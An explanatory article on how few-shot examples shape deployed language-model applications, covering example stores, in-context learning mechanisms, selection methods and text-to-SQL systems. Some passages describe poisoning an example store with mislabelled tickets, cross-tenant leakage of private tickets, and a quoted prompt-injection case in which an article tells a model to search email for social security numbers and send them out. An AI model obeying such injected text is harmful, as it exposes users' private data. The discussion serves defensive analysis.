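# Few-shot examples in deployed AI applications: how they improve performance, and how they can be manipulated or leaked

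## What are few-shot examples, and where do deployed applications get them?

Few-shot examples are sample inputs, each paired with the output a developer wants, that an application gives to a language model so that the model will copy the pattern. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes in some text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation. For example, a company that wants a model to sort its mail can write a prompt that describes the categories, shows four or five old letters with the right category under each, and ends with a new letter. The company then reads the new letter's category from what the model writes next.

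All of this has to fit in the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can consider for one answer. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Prompt engineering*, windows range from roughly 100,000 to a million tokens.

The vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. At the time, developers usually adapted a model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples and so changing its weights (the internal numbers that determine its output). Brown and colleagues left the weights unchanged and tested GPT-3 with three kinds of prompt: zero-shot, which contained only a written instruction; one-shot, which added one demonstration; and few-shot, which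 included as many demonstrations as would fit in the model's 2,048-token window, typically 10 to 100. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. They called adapting to a task from the prompt alone "in-context learning", and deliberately left open whether the model learns anything new or only recognises a pattern from its training.

In-context learning lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt. If a developer replaces them, the next answer can change without any retraining. The number of examples used has also fallen since GPT-3. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, written for its current Claude models, recommends three to five.

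Examples in a prompt can show a model details that the instructions leave out. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* compares two prompts that ask for a phone's specifications in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. The first prompt has no examples, and the output has capitalized field names, such as "Network". The second adds one worked example, about a Wi-Fi device, with field names in lower case. The phone's field names then come out in lower case too, although the prompt doesn't mention capitalization. This helps developers who would struggle to spell out every detail of a format. However, a handful of examples usually fits more than one rule, so Google Cloud advises developers to include clear instructions with their examples, since a model may otherwise pick up a pattern that nobody intended.

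A retrieved document, by contrast, supplies facts. If a customer asks how long she has to return a pair of boots, the application can look up the returns policy and paste it into the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model should then repeat what the policy says about boots, whereas it should not copy facts from a few-shot example, such as the Wi-Fi device's network speed, into an answer about a phone.

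### The parts of a deployed prompt

Consider a support-ticket router that a software firm runs for several customer companies at once. (Such customers, sharing one application, are its tenants.) Each tenant's customers write in with questions and complaints, and the router decides which team should handle each one. The firm keeps 1,000 past tickets, with the correct team recorded beside each, and for every new ticket its software picks out the four that most resemble it. The router is imaginary, but every part of it comes from ordinary practice. One of its prompts might look like this:

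```
INSTRUCTION
Assign the support ticket to one team: Billing, Technical, Returns or Accounts.
Reply with the name of the team only.

EXAMPLES
Ticket: I was charged twice for my March order.           Team: Billing
Ticket: My invoice shows a plan I cancelled in May.       Team: Billing
Ticket: Please refund the kettle I sent back last week.   Team: Returns
Ticket: My card was declined but the money has gone.      Team: Billing

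NEW TICKET
Ticket: You have taken two payments for one pair of boots.
Team:
```

The firm's developers write the instruction at the top, which many people call the system prompt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, reserves "system" for messages from OpenAI and uses "developer" for messages from whoever builds the application. The distinction matters because system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages.

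OpenAI suggests placing few-shot examples in the developer's message, after the instructions and before any background material that changes from one request to the next. A developer can also present them as earlier turns of a conversation, because OpenAI lets developers submit "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. Either way, the deploying firm's software puts the examples into the prompt, though the firm may not have written them. In the router, members of the public wrote the tickets and support staff assigned each one to a team.

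The new ticket comes last, and anyone who can fill in a tenant's support form can write it. This order is common but far from universal. Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a guide to building a very similar application, puts the instructions, nine examples and the customer's ticket in a single user message, with the ticket before the examples. Tags mark where each part begins and ends so the model can tell them apart.

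Very few people see the whole prompt. Users typically see their own messages and the replies, as OpenAI notes, and may not know that a developer's message exists. The man who complained about his boots might get an automatic acknowledgement, and the tenant's staff see the ticket and the name of a team. Only the firm that runs the router and the company that hosts the model handle the four examples.

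It is hard to know how many applications work this way. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, examined 2,163 prompt templates (prompts with blanks for the changing parts) from open-source projects and found that 19.9% contained examples, usually near the end of the template. The projects date from January 2024 or earlier. A language model labeled the templates, and human checkers agreed with about 86% of its labels. The count may also miss templates that have only an empty slot where examples will go later. The result is a rough estimate for open-source software of that period, and commercial applications could easily differ.

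### Four sources of examples

The simplest way to get examples is for the developer to write them. OpenAI illustrates the method with three short product reviews, labelled positive, neutral and negative. It also advises developers to keep their production prompts in the application's code, where every change goes through code review and tests. Examples kept there get about as much scrutiny as the rest of the code. But Anthropic points out that a developer will struggle to fit enough examples into one prompt if customers write in about hundreds of different things.

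The usual remedy is an example store, a database from which the application picks a few examples for each request. A common way to pick them is by similarity to the new input. The software first converts every stored input into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then converts the new input the same way and picks the examples with the closest lists.

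Doyle (2024), in *Classification with Claude*, stored 68 insurance tickets, each labelled with one of ten categories, and added up to five of the most similar ones to the prompt for each new ticket. On 68 test tickets, accuracy rose from 74% with category descriptions alone to 94% with the retrieved examples. The gain is large, but the test was very small, and the difference amounts to 14 tickets. An older Claude model also wrote both sets of tickets, so the stored ones may resemble the test ones more closely than they would real ones. Anthropic reports a similar improvement, from 71% to 93%, but attributes it to the same recipe, so the two figures are hardly independent.

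Example stores are also available as commercial products. Google Cloud's *Example Store overview* describes one that several applications can share, where a new example takes effect as soon as someone uploads it, without a code change or new release. This helps developers fix bad answers quickly, but it also lets anyone who can write to the store change how every connected application behaves without touching the code that reviewers look at.

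A third source is the application's own traffic. Google Cloud encourages developers to add an example whenever the application answers badly or receives a strange or hostile query. Anthropic suggests using real customer messages to teach a router to recognize indirect requests, such as "I've been waiting for two weeks," which may be a question about an order. In both cases, a person chooses which examples to include.

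Some products remove that step. LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples* describes a feature of LangSmith, the company's testing platform, in which a model grades other models' output. When a human reviewer corrects a grade, LangChain automatically stores the correction as an example and includes it in the grading model's prompt. That model never deals with customers, but the router could use the same loop. If a support worker at one tenant moved a ticket from Returns to Billing, the corrected ticket would join the 1,000. A customer would have written the text, a tenant's employee would have chosen the label, and possibly nobody at the firm would have read either.

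The fourth source is the model itself, when it works as an agent. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) describes an agent that kept a full record of each task it completed successfully, including its plan, reasoning and actions. At each decision in a later task, the agent retrieved the most similar parts of those records and used them as examples. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which the agent moves around and handles objects, its success rate rose from 73% to 89%. On a set of database tasks, it rose from 75% to 79%.

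The agent saved these records whenever a task succeeded, and no human checked them one by one. An agent can succeed despite a bad decision along the way, and Sarukkai and colleagues found that some "successful" records led to failures when the agent later imitated them. An early mistake can also spread, since each record shapes the attempts that produce the next ones. To address this, the researchers scored each record by the success rate of the tasks for which the agent had retrieved it, giving extra weight to tasks in which it retrieved the record often. They then kept the best-scoring record for each training task.

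Agents can save other things besides worked examples. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) have an agent condense its past runs into short tips, such as how to recover from a particular kind of failure, and add the relevant tips to later prompts. These tips are closer to instructions than to examples, but they also come from the agent's past runs, and an attacker who can reach one kind of memory may well be able to reach the other.

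### Who can write an example, and who can learn what it says

This raises two security questions. The first is integrity, or who can add or change examples and so influence the answers. The router's developers can. If corrections flow into the store, so can support staff at every tenant and, in part, any member of the public whose ticket ends up there. A single bad ticket is only a thousandth of the store, but it makes up a quarter of the examples in any prompt that includes it. Because the tenants share a store, a ticket that came in through one company can also affect how the router treats another company's customers.

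The other question is who can find out what the examples contain. Past tickets are full of names, order numbers and private troubles. One sample ticket in Anthropic's guide, presumably invented, is a thank-you note about a father's funeral, signed with the writer's full name. Real support mail contains plenty like it. The router may well put a ticket from one tenant's customer in the prompt for another tenant's customer. The second customer never sees that prompt, but the reply depends on it and so may reveal some of what the ticket said. A one-word reply can reveal little, but Anthropic's version of the router also returns a sentence or so of reasoning, which can reveal more.

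People who can add or change examples are often unable to find out what the other examples contain, and vice versa. A member of the public may get a ticket into the store without learning what else is in it, while someone who can only send queries may learn about the examples without being able to change them.

Tampering with examples is easy to confuse with prompt injection, in which a model obeys text from an untrusted source as an instruction. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The last line of the article is an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security number) and send any matches to an outside address. OpenAI's rule is that quoted text and tool outputs have no authority of their own, so the model should ignore commands in them unless someone with authority has told it to follow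 them. If it's unclear whether the user meant to include the command, the model should ask.

A stored ticket could contain a command like that, which would make it an injection inside an example. But an example can mislead the model without containing a command. Suppose somebody adds "I was charged twice for my order" to the store with "Returns" as the team. A filter for suspicious instructions would not catch it, because it contains none. The developer has also told the model to rely on the examples, and the prompt in Doyle's classifier includes that instruction explicitly. A model could therefore follow OpenAI's rule, ignore every stray command in the store, and still send the man with the boots to Returns.

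## Why does a model follow the examples it is shown?

When a prompt shows four tickets, each with a team beside it, the most likely text to follow a fifth ticket is a team name chosen the same way. Researchers agree on this, but they disagree about what the model takes from the examples and how it uses that information. Each explanation implies a different amount of harm from one wrong example.

### What an example conveys

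The four examples in the router's prompt show some of the allowed outputs (Billing and Returns), the format (one word after "Team:"), the kind of input to expect (short complaints from shoppers), and the mapping (which tickets go to which team).

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that the mapping from inputs to labels is not the main reason examples help. The researchers tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters (weights) to GPT-3's 175 billion, on up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with 16 examples in each prompt. When they replaced every correct label with one drawn at random from the allowed labels, performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

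Damaging the other three things usually lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict a label from an input. When the format was broken, by listing inputs without labels or labels without inputs, the model did about as badly as with no examples. Min and colleagues concluded that the models could already do these tasks, and that the examples mostly indicated which one to do.

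This result is easy to overstate. When a task has two labels, a random label is right half the time. Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. These kept at least 92% of the benefit in three of four combinations of model and task type, but caused a drop of nearly 10% in the fourth. Some individual effects were also larger than the averages. On one set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered one model's score by almost 14 points.

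Flipping every label is a harsher test, because the examples are then all wrong in the same way. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) did this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, using six classification tasks with 16 examples per class. The test questions kept their original labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score below 50%. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while the scores of small models barely changed. Wei and colleagues concluded that models gain the ability to override what they learned in training as they get larger.

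"Larger language models do in-context learning differently" also reports that instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as written instructions, made models less likely to follow examples that contradicted what they had already learned. When the examples had flipped labels, Google's PaLM followed them often enough that its accuracy, measured against the correct labels, fell as low as 31%. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, never did worse than guessing. But Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM when the labels were meaningless ("foo" and "bar" in place of "negative" and "positive"), so instruction tuning helped the model learn a new mapping when nothing contradicted it.

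Later work has confirmed that models can follow wrong labels, but has weakened the claim that a model's size determines whether it does. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with little more than a billion parameters learned flipped labels from examples, but *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models matched inverted sentiment labels only about half the time, no better than guessing. Training also matters. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), extra training on examples with arbitrary symbols for labels restored models' ability to follow flipped labels after instruction tuning had removed it.

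Even so, preferences from pretraining seem to persist. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) found that models use the labels and can learn truly new tasks from them, but that no number of examples fully removed those preferences. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that examples alone worked very badly on a navigation puzzle with "Yes" and "No" swapped. Nearly all of these measurements come from models of 2022 and 2023 or from small open ones. They show that the mapping can matter, but they don't measure how often a current commercial model would follow a wrong one.

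### Examples as evidence about the task

One theory can explain both the random-label and the flipped-label results. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that a training document usually sticks to one subject and style. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model therefore has to infer what kind of document it is processing. A few-shot prompt is an unusual document, but the model can similarly infer what its parts have in common. Xie and colleagues call what the parts share a concept, and for the router it is the firm's convention for assigning tickets.

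The model's prediction is then an average over all the concepts it considers possible, in which a concept counts for more the better it fits the prompt:

```
p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of
                     p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)
```

(Xie and colleagues write an integral because there may be infinitely many concepts.) By Bayes' rule, the last term is proportional to the concept's prior, which is how plausible it was before the examples were seen, multiplied by how likely the examples would be if the concept were true.

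Suppose the router's model assigns probability to only two conventions for tickets from customers who were charged twice. The usual convention sends nine in ten of these tickets to Billing and the rest to Returns. The unusual one reverses the proportions, perhaps because the Returns team issues all refunds. Before any examples, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the usual convention. An example that sends a double charge to Returns has a probability of 0.9 under the unusual convention and 0.1 under the usual one, so each such example multiplies the odds of the unusual convention by nine.

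| Double charges labelled "Returns" in the prompt | Odds, usual to unusual | Probability of the unusual convention | Probability that the model answers "Returns" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 to 9 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 1 to 81 | about 99% | 89% |

The last column is the average from the formula. With two examples, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The prediction changes fastest when the two conventions are about equally plausible, and after that extra examples add little.

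On this account, the harm from one wrong example depends on the other examples in the prompt. A correctly labelled double charge multiplies the odds by nine in the other direction, so it exactly cancels one wrong example. The ticket about the kettle is equally likely under both conventions, so it cancels nothing. Random labels on a two-label task are right about as often as they are wrong, so their evidence roughly cancels out and the prior determines the result, as Min and colleagues found. Flipped labels all favour the same convention, so enough of them can overcome the prior. An example's effect depends on which convention it suggests, which is not quite the same as whether it is correct. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* that even correct examples can lower accuracy.

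Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of examples grows, the prediction becomes the best possible one. The weight of a rival concept relative to the true one shrinks like e^(nr), where n is the number of examples and r is the average logarithm of the rival's likelihood divided by the true concept's. If the unusual convention is the true one and every example sends a double charge to Returns, r is −ln 9, or about −2.2. The proof needs strong assumptions. The training text must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that produce text by moving between unseen states. The true concept must be among those in the training text, and each example must reveal more about it than the prompt's unnatural layout obscures. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

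Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in a real model. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, they gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers from a particular personality, such as a narcissist. The model's own answers changed slowly at first, then suddenly, and then levelled off, as Bayes' rule would suggest. A fitted Bayesian formula predicted the model's answer probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. But the evidence in the formula had to grow more slowly than the number of examples, whereas the router calculation counts every example equally. The close fit also doesn't prove that the model applies Bayes' rule, because some other process could produce the same curve.

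Two more recent results seem to conflict. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, fed six open models sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. In each case, they could recover approximately correct Bayesian probabilities for the hidden states from the model's internal activity, and altering that activity changed the predictions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context. Both results can be true, because Balcells and colleagues used artificial sequences very similar to those in Xie's theory, while *From Prompts to Posteriors* covers a much wider range of problems. Support tickets are more like the problems in that wider range, so the table above is better read as a guide to the direction and rough shape of the effect than as a forecast.

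### What happens inside the model

The Bayesian account describes only a model's predictions. Other researchers have looked for the parts of the model that produce them. Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that work together to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose the text has contained A followed by B, and A has just appeared again. The process has two steps:

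1. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so B now carries the information "I come after A".
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, looks for a token with the mark "after A", finds B, and makes B more likely as the next token.

The router's prompt ends with "Team:". Literal copying would favour whatever followed "Team:" earlier in the prompt, which was Billing three times and Returns once. Olsson and colleagues suggest that in larger models the same heads also match text that is similar but not identical, so the label of the most similar ticket would count most. If that is right, an example with the wrong label does most harm when it closely resembles the new ticket. An application that retrieves examples by similarity would routinely choose examples that closely resemble the new ticket, including any with wrong labels.

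"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. Across the 34 transformers studied, the heads appeared in training at the same point as a sudden improvement in the use of context. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of that improvement. For large models, the evidence was only correlational, as the paper acknowledges.

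Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed a different mechanism, in which a model first compresses its examples into a single list of numbers, called a task vector, and then applies that to the new input. To test this, they gave a model examples of a task followed by a dummy question, and copied its internal state at the last position from a middle layer. They then ran the model on a real question with no examples, and inserted the copied state at the same layer. Across 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the model had achieved with the examples.

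In another test, they showed the model examples of one task, such as putting verbs in the past tense, but inserted the vector from another, such as adding "-ing". The model did the vector's task 95% of the time with this pair of tasks, and 77% and 78% of the time with two other pairs. So once the vector exists, the model seems to rely on it and largely ignore the examples.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. They ran GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on many prompts for each task and recorded every head's average output. Then they shuffled the labels, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and restored the recorded average for one head at a time to see how much likelier the right answer became. They picked the ten heads with the largest effect and added up their averages to get what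 they called a function vector. Adding this vector to prompts with shuffled labels raised accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%. With no examples at all, it raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. (They counted only questions that the model could already answer with ten good examples.)

Those ten heads attend mainly to the outputs in the examples. In the router, these outputs would be the team names, which a tenant's support worker can change by correcting a ticket. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples. If so, one wrong ticket in four would shift the vector without replacing it. The shift could also affect a new ticket that doesn't resemble the wrong one, since the vector summarises the whole task.

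Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks with ten examples each, and disabled heads by replacing their output with an average. Some heads score fairly high on both the induction and function-vector measures, so they repeated the test without disabling those heads. In models with over a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as disabling heads at random.

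Olsson and colleagues had reached a different conclusion partly because they measured in-context learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads do matter for this measure, but that the measure is a poor guide to how well a model uses a handful of examples. They also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, so simple copying may be a stage on the way to the more abstract mechanism. For few-shot prompts, the evidence is stronger for function vectors than for induction heads, though it covers only fairly small models and tasks with short answers.

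### Is the model training itself on the examples?

A more ambitious account is that the model does a kind of training while it reads. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which measures the error on some examples and then changes the weights slightly to reduce it. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simplified attention layer can produce the same prediction as one step of gradient descent without changing its own weights.

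The algebra is short. Take a linear model that predicts an output y from an input x by multiplying x by a matrix W, and start with W at zero. After one step of gradient descent on N examples, its prediction for a new input x is

```
prediction = (η / N) × sum over examples of  yᵢ × (xᵢ · x)
```

where η is the size of the step and xᵢ · x measures how similar an example's input is to the new one. In other words, each example votes for its own output, with a weight that depends on its similarity to the new input. An attention layer can compute such a sum directly. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a simplified layer of this kind on random linear problems, it ended up making almost the same predictions as gradient descent.

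Under the formula, a wrong example gets one vote in N, scaled by its similarity to the new ticket, and the order of the examples makes no difference. A single step has no equivalent of the sudden tipping that Bigelow and colleagues observed.

The problem is whether any of this applies to a real language model. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves expected their results to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, made several objections:

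- The earlier experiments trained models directly on sequences of examples, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text and picks up the ability along the way.
- The construction needs some weight matrices in which over 99.99% of the entries are zero. The matrices in LLaMA, a real language model, are far denser.
- Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but reordering the examples in a prompt changes a language model's answers.
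- In tests on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, fine-tuning on a set of examples and putting the same examples in the prompt changed the model's outputs in different ways.

Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. The second objection is weaker than it looks, since a model might do something similar with different weights. The last objection is hard to answer because it rests on a comparison of the two processes in an actual language model.

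### Testing the accounts on wrong examples

The accounts differ partly in how they treat an example's position. In the router calculation, as in a single step of gradient descent, a wrong example does the same harm wherever it appears. In real models, position matters. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave small models eight examples, seven of them with the same misleading label. Putting the one helpful example last, just before the question, raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while putting it first had no effect. Kossen and colleagues also found that models give more weight to labels near the question. An attacker would therefore care about where an example appears in the prompt, as well as whether it gets in.

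Liu's main experiment concerns the set of allowed outputs. When all eight examples carried the same label, six models with up to 8 billion parameters scored 12% or less on questions whose correct answer was the other label, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. Liu then used five nonsense words as labels, mixed so there was no single word to copy. The models assigned 42–67% of the probability to those five words and less than 0.2% to the sensible answer. Liu argues that this contradicts the Bayesian account, because nonsense labels fit no coherent concept and so should carry no information.

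The experiment counts against a narrow version of the Bayesian account, in which the model considers only tasks that make ordinary sense, but it doesn't seem to rule out the account as a whole. "Answers in this document come from a list of odd words" is a reasonable hypothesis, and eight odd words are good evidence for it. Liu's stronger evidence comes from inside the models. In a small Llama model, the right answer could be read from the middle layers nearly 100% of the time, but later layers overrode it. This fits the view that the model has the right answer and the examples override it. However, a Bayesian could reply that the formula describes only the final output, not the order in which the layers use the evidence. These models also had no instruction tuning. In one instruction-tuned model using its normal chat format, the gap shrank to 18 points.

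Some of these accounts are therefore compatible. Bayes' rule roughly describes when a model will change its answer, and function vectors are the best-supported mechanism for how it does so. The gradient-descent account has the least support in real language models. Under each account, the model uses a wrong example in the same way as a right one.

None of these explanations includes a separate check on who wrote an example, either. In the Bayesian formula, an example's weight depends on how well its text and label fit each concept. The heads that build a function vector draw mainly on the labels. OpenAI's ranking of messages by authority doesn't help, because the examples arrive inside the developer's message. A developer could add a note that a particular ticket is unverified, and the model might give that ticket less weight, but the note is only more text for the model to interpret. Without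 such a note, the prompt is the same whether a careful employee filed a double charge under Returns for a good reason or an attacker filed it there, so the model can't tell the two cases apart.

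## How are examples chosen, and how much do they help current models?

The imaginary ticket router keeps 1,000 past tickets and shows the model four of them at a time. How the software picks those four affects how well the model sorts new tickets and determines whose past tickets it copies. A more basic question is whether a current model needs examples at all.

### Four ways to pick examples

A developer can choose one set of examples and send it with every request. A fixed set is easy to review but leaves out many kinds of complaint.

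Random sampling draws new examples from the store for each request, regardless of the new ticket's content, so researchers mostly use it as a baseline. It also reproduces any imbalance in the store. If only 50 of the 1,000 tickets belong to Accounts, about 81% of random draws of four will contain no Accounts ticket. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, avoided this imbalance by taking one example from each category in turn until they had enough.

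Nearest-neighbour selection uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the meaning of a text. The software usually compares two lists by their cosine similarity:

```
similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results gives a · b. |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared numbers. A similarity of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the method. In this example, the new ticket, about two payments for one pair of boots, has the embedding (3, 1, 0).

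| Stored ticket | Team | Embedding | Similarity to the new ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was charged twice for my March order. | Billing | (4, 1, 0) | 0.997 |
| My invoice shows a plan I cancelled in May. | Billing | (3, 0, 1) | 0.90 |
| Please refund the kettle I sent back last week. | Returns | (2, 3, 0) | 0.79 |
| I can't log in since I changed my email. | Accounts | (0, 1, 4) | 0.08 |

For the top row, a · b is 3×4 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 13, and √10 × √17 is about 13.04. If the router takes two examples, it takes the two Billing tickets. The calculation doesn't use the team column, so the router could still pick a ticket labeled with the wrong team.

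TF-IDF (short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency") also looks for the nearest neighbours, but it compares words instead of meanings. Each text becomes a list with one number for every word in the store's vocabulary:

```
weight of a word = times it appears in the text
                   × ln(number of texts / number of texts containing it)
```

If 800 of the 1,000 tickets contain "for", the word gets a weight of ln(1.25), or about 0.2. If 20 contain "invoice", it gets ln(50), or about 3.9. Two texts therefore score as similar when they share rare words. The method is predictable and takes little compute, but the boots ticket and "I was charged twice for my March order" share only the word "for", so TF-IDF would hardly connect them even though they make the same complaint.

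Even so, TF-IDF gave the best results for six of the seven models that Tang and colleagues tested, ahead of embeddings and random sampling. The models had to sort software requirements, such as a rule about how fast a page must load. Requirements documents reuse a technical vocabulary, which probably suits TF-IDF's keyword matching. The embeddings also came from SimCSE, a 2021 method, and a newer one might have done better. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that keyword matching is the better choice for support mail.

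### Examples in systems that write database queries

Companies keep much of their data in databases that can only be searched with SQL, a specialised programming language. In text-to-SQL, a language model turns a question like "How many boots did we sell in May?" into an SQL query. Each few-shot example pairs a past question with a correct query. Researchers can easily score the model by running its query and a correct one, then checking whether the results match. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which they do.

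The clearest measurement of what examples contribute by themselves comes from Miyaji, Fernandes and colleagues, in *Enhancing Text-to-SQL with In-Context Learning*. They used CHESS, an existing system in which one agent gathers information about the database, another narrows down the tables, a third writes the query and a fourth tests it. They ran it on GPT-4o and varied only the examples given to the agent that writes the query. Ten fixed examples raised execution accuracy from 59.31% to 65.26%, and ten examples retrieved separately for each question by embedding similarity raised it to 69.48%.

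The experiment covered one model and one financial database with 8 tables from the public benchmark BIRD. Miyaji and colleagues don't state where their examples came from. If the example store held near-copies of the test questions, the figure for retrieval is too high.

Miyaji and colleagues found that retrieved examples reduced the number of errors by about a quarter. For every 100 errors made without examples, the number that named a table or column that doesn't exist fell from 35 to about 30, while mistakes in joining tables fell from 27 to about 16. Because errors overall fell faster than naming errors, the share of naming errors rose from 35% to 40%. Miyaji and colleagues suspect that the model copied names from similar but misleading examples, which may have happened in some cases. Overall, the examples seem to have helped more with the structure of a query than with the names in it.

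SQLGenie, a system built at Amazon, uses examples mainly to save time. Ghosh, Jain and Yenigalla (2025), in *SQLGenie*, looked at 14,000 queries and found that just 350 templates accounted for more than 93% of them. Analysts mostly want the same things with a different date, place or product. If the system has already answered a question, it can adapt the old query:

1. A small model replaces the names, numbers and codes in the user's question with blanks. A question about influencers aged 18 in San Francisco then becomes identical to one about influencers aged 30 in Tokyo.
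2. The system compares the embedding of this masked question with those of the questions in its example store.
3. If any stored question scores above a threshold, the system puts the nearest ones in the prompt with their queries, and a model writes the new query.
4. If none does, a slower process takes over. One agent plans the work and looks up missing information, another writes the query, and a critic agent looks for errors and sends the query back for revision.

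By reusing old queries, this hybrid answered about 2,460 questions from a realistic internal setup in an average of 13.9 seconds each, with 81.5% accuracy. Using the slow process throughout raised accuracy to 84.6% but took 48.7 seconds per question.

The hybrid also beat the best single model, Claude 3.7 without examples, by 18 points, but not all of that gain comes from the examples. SQLGenie also trims the database description, corrects misspelled values and tests each query on small dummy tables. Removing the trimming alone lowered accuracy by about 4.6 points. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test the system with only the examples removed. When they varied the threshold, accuracy stayed fairly stable while the time taken rose sharply above 0.75. But a higher threshold replaces examples with the slow process, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the examples either.

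SQLGenie also adds examples to its store automatically. It stores a new query as a "verified" example once its critic agent, a language model, finds no more problems with it, so any mistake the critic misses becomes an example for the next similar question. If a user gives negative feedback, the system reruns the slow process several times in the background, combines the results and keeps the improved query.

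In *ADEPT-SQL*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2025) report the most impressive figure of the three systems, and the hardest to interpret. They built the system for the petroleum industry and tested it on a petrochemical company's database of over 100 tables. On the 62 hardest questions, it reached 97%, compared with 48% for DIN-SQL, an earlier method, with the same model, and 3% for the model alone. With a much smaller model of 7 billion parameters, it still reached 90%.

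ADEPT-SQL takes its examples from the database's own log, choosing queries that have run successfully more than three times. A language model writes a question to go with each query, and a specialist confirms the pair. SQLGenie's store has no such human check. When ADEPT-SQL finds a matching example, it leaves the description of the tables out of the prompt, because the old query already contains the relevant names. This keeps the prompt short but leaves the model with little information besides the examples.

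However, Chen and colleagues built the store for this test from the test questions themselves. They collected 66 questions with correct queries, removed the duplicates, and stored the remaining 29 pairs. For two public databases, they describe changing the specific values in stored queries to keep the answers out of the prompt, but it is unclear whether they did this for the company's database. Even if they did, nearly every test question probably had a close match in the store. The 97% therefore measures how well the system handles questions similar to its stored examples. That is useful if most of a company's questions are repeats, as they were at Amazon, but it doesn't show how well the system handles new ones. They also didn't test the system without its examples.

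### How many examples are too many?

GPT-3's small context window limited developers to a few dozen examples. As windows grew, researchers tried "many-shot" prompting, with hundreds or thousands of examples. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reported large gains on a wide range of tasks. According to a summary by Tang and colleagues, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found that performance kept improving with hundreds of examples when a task had many possible labels.

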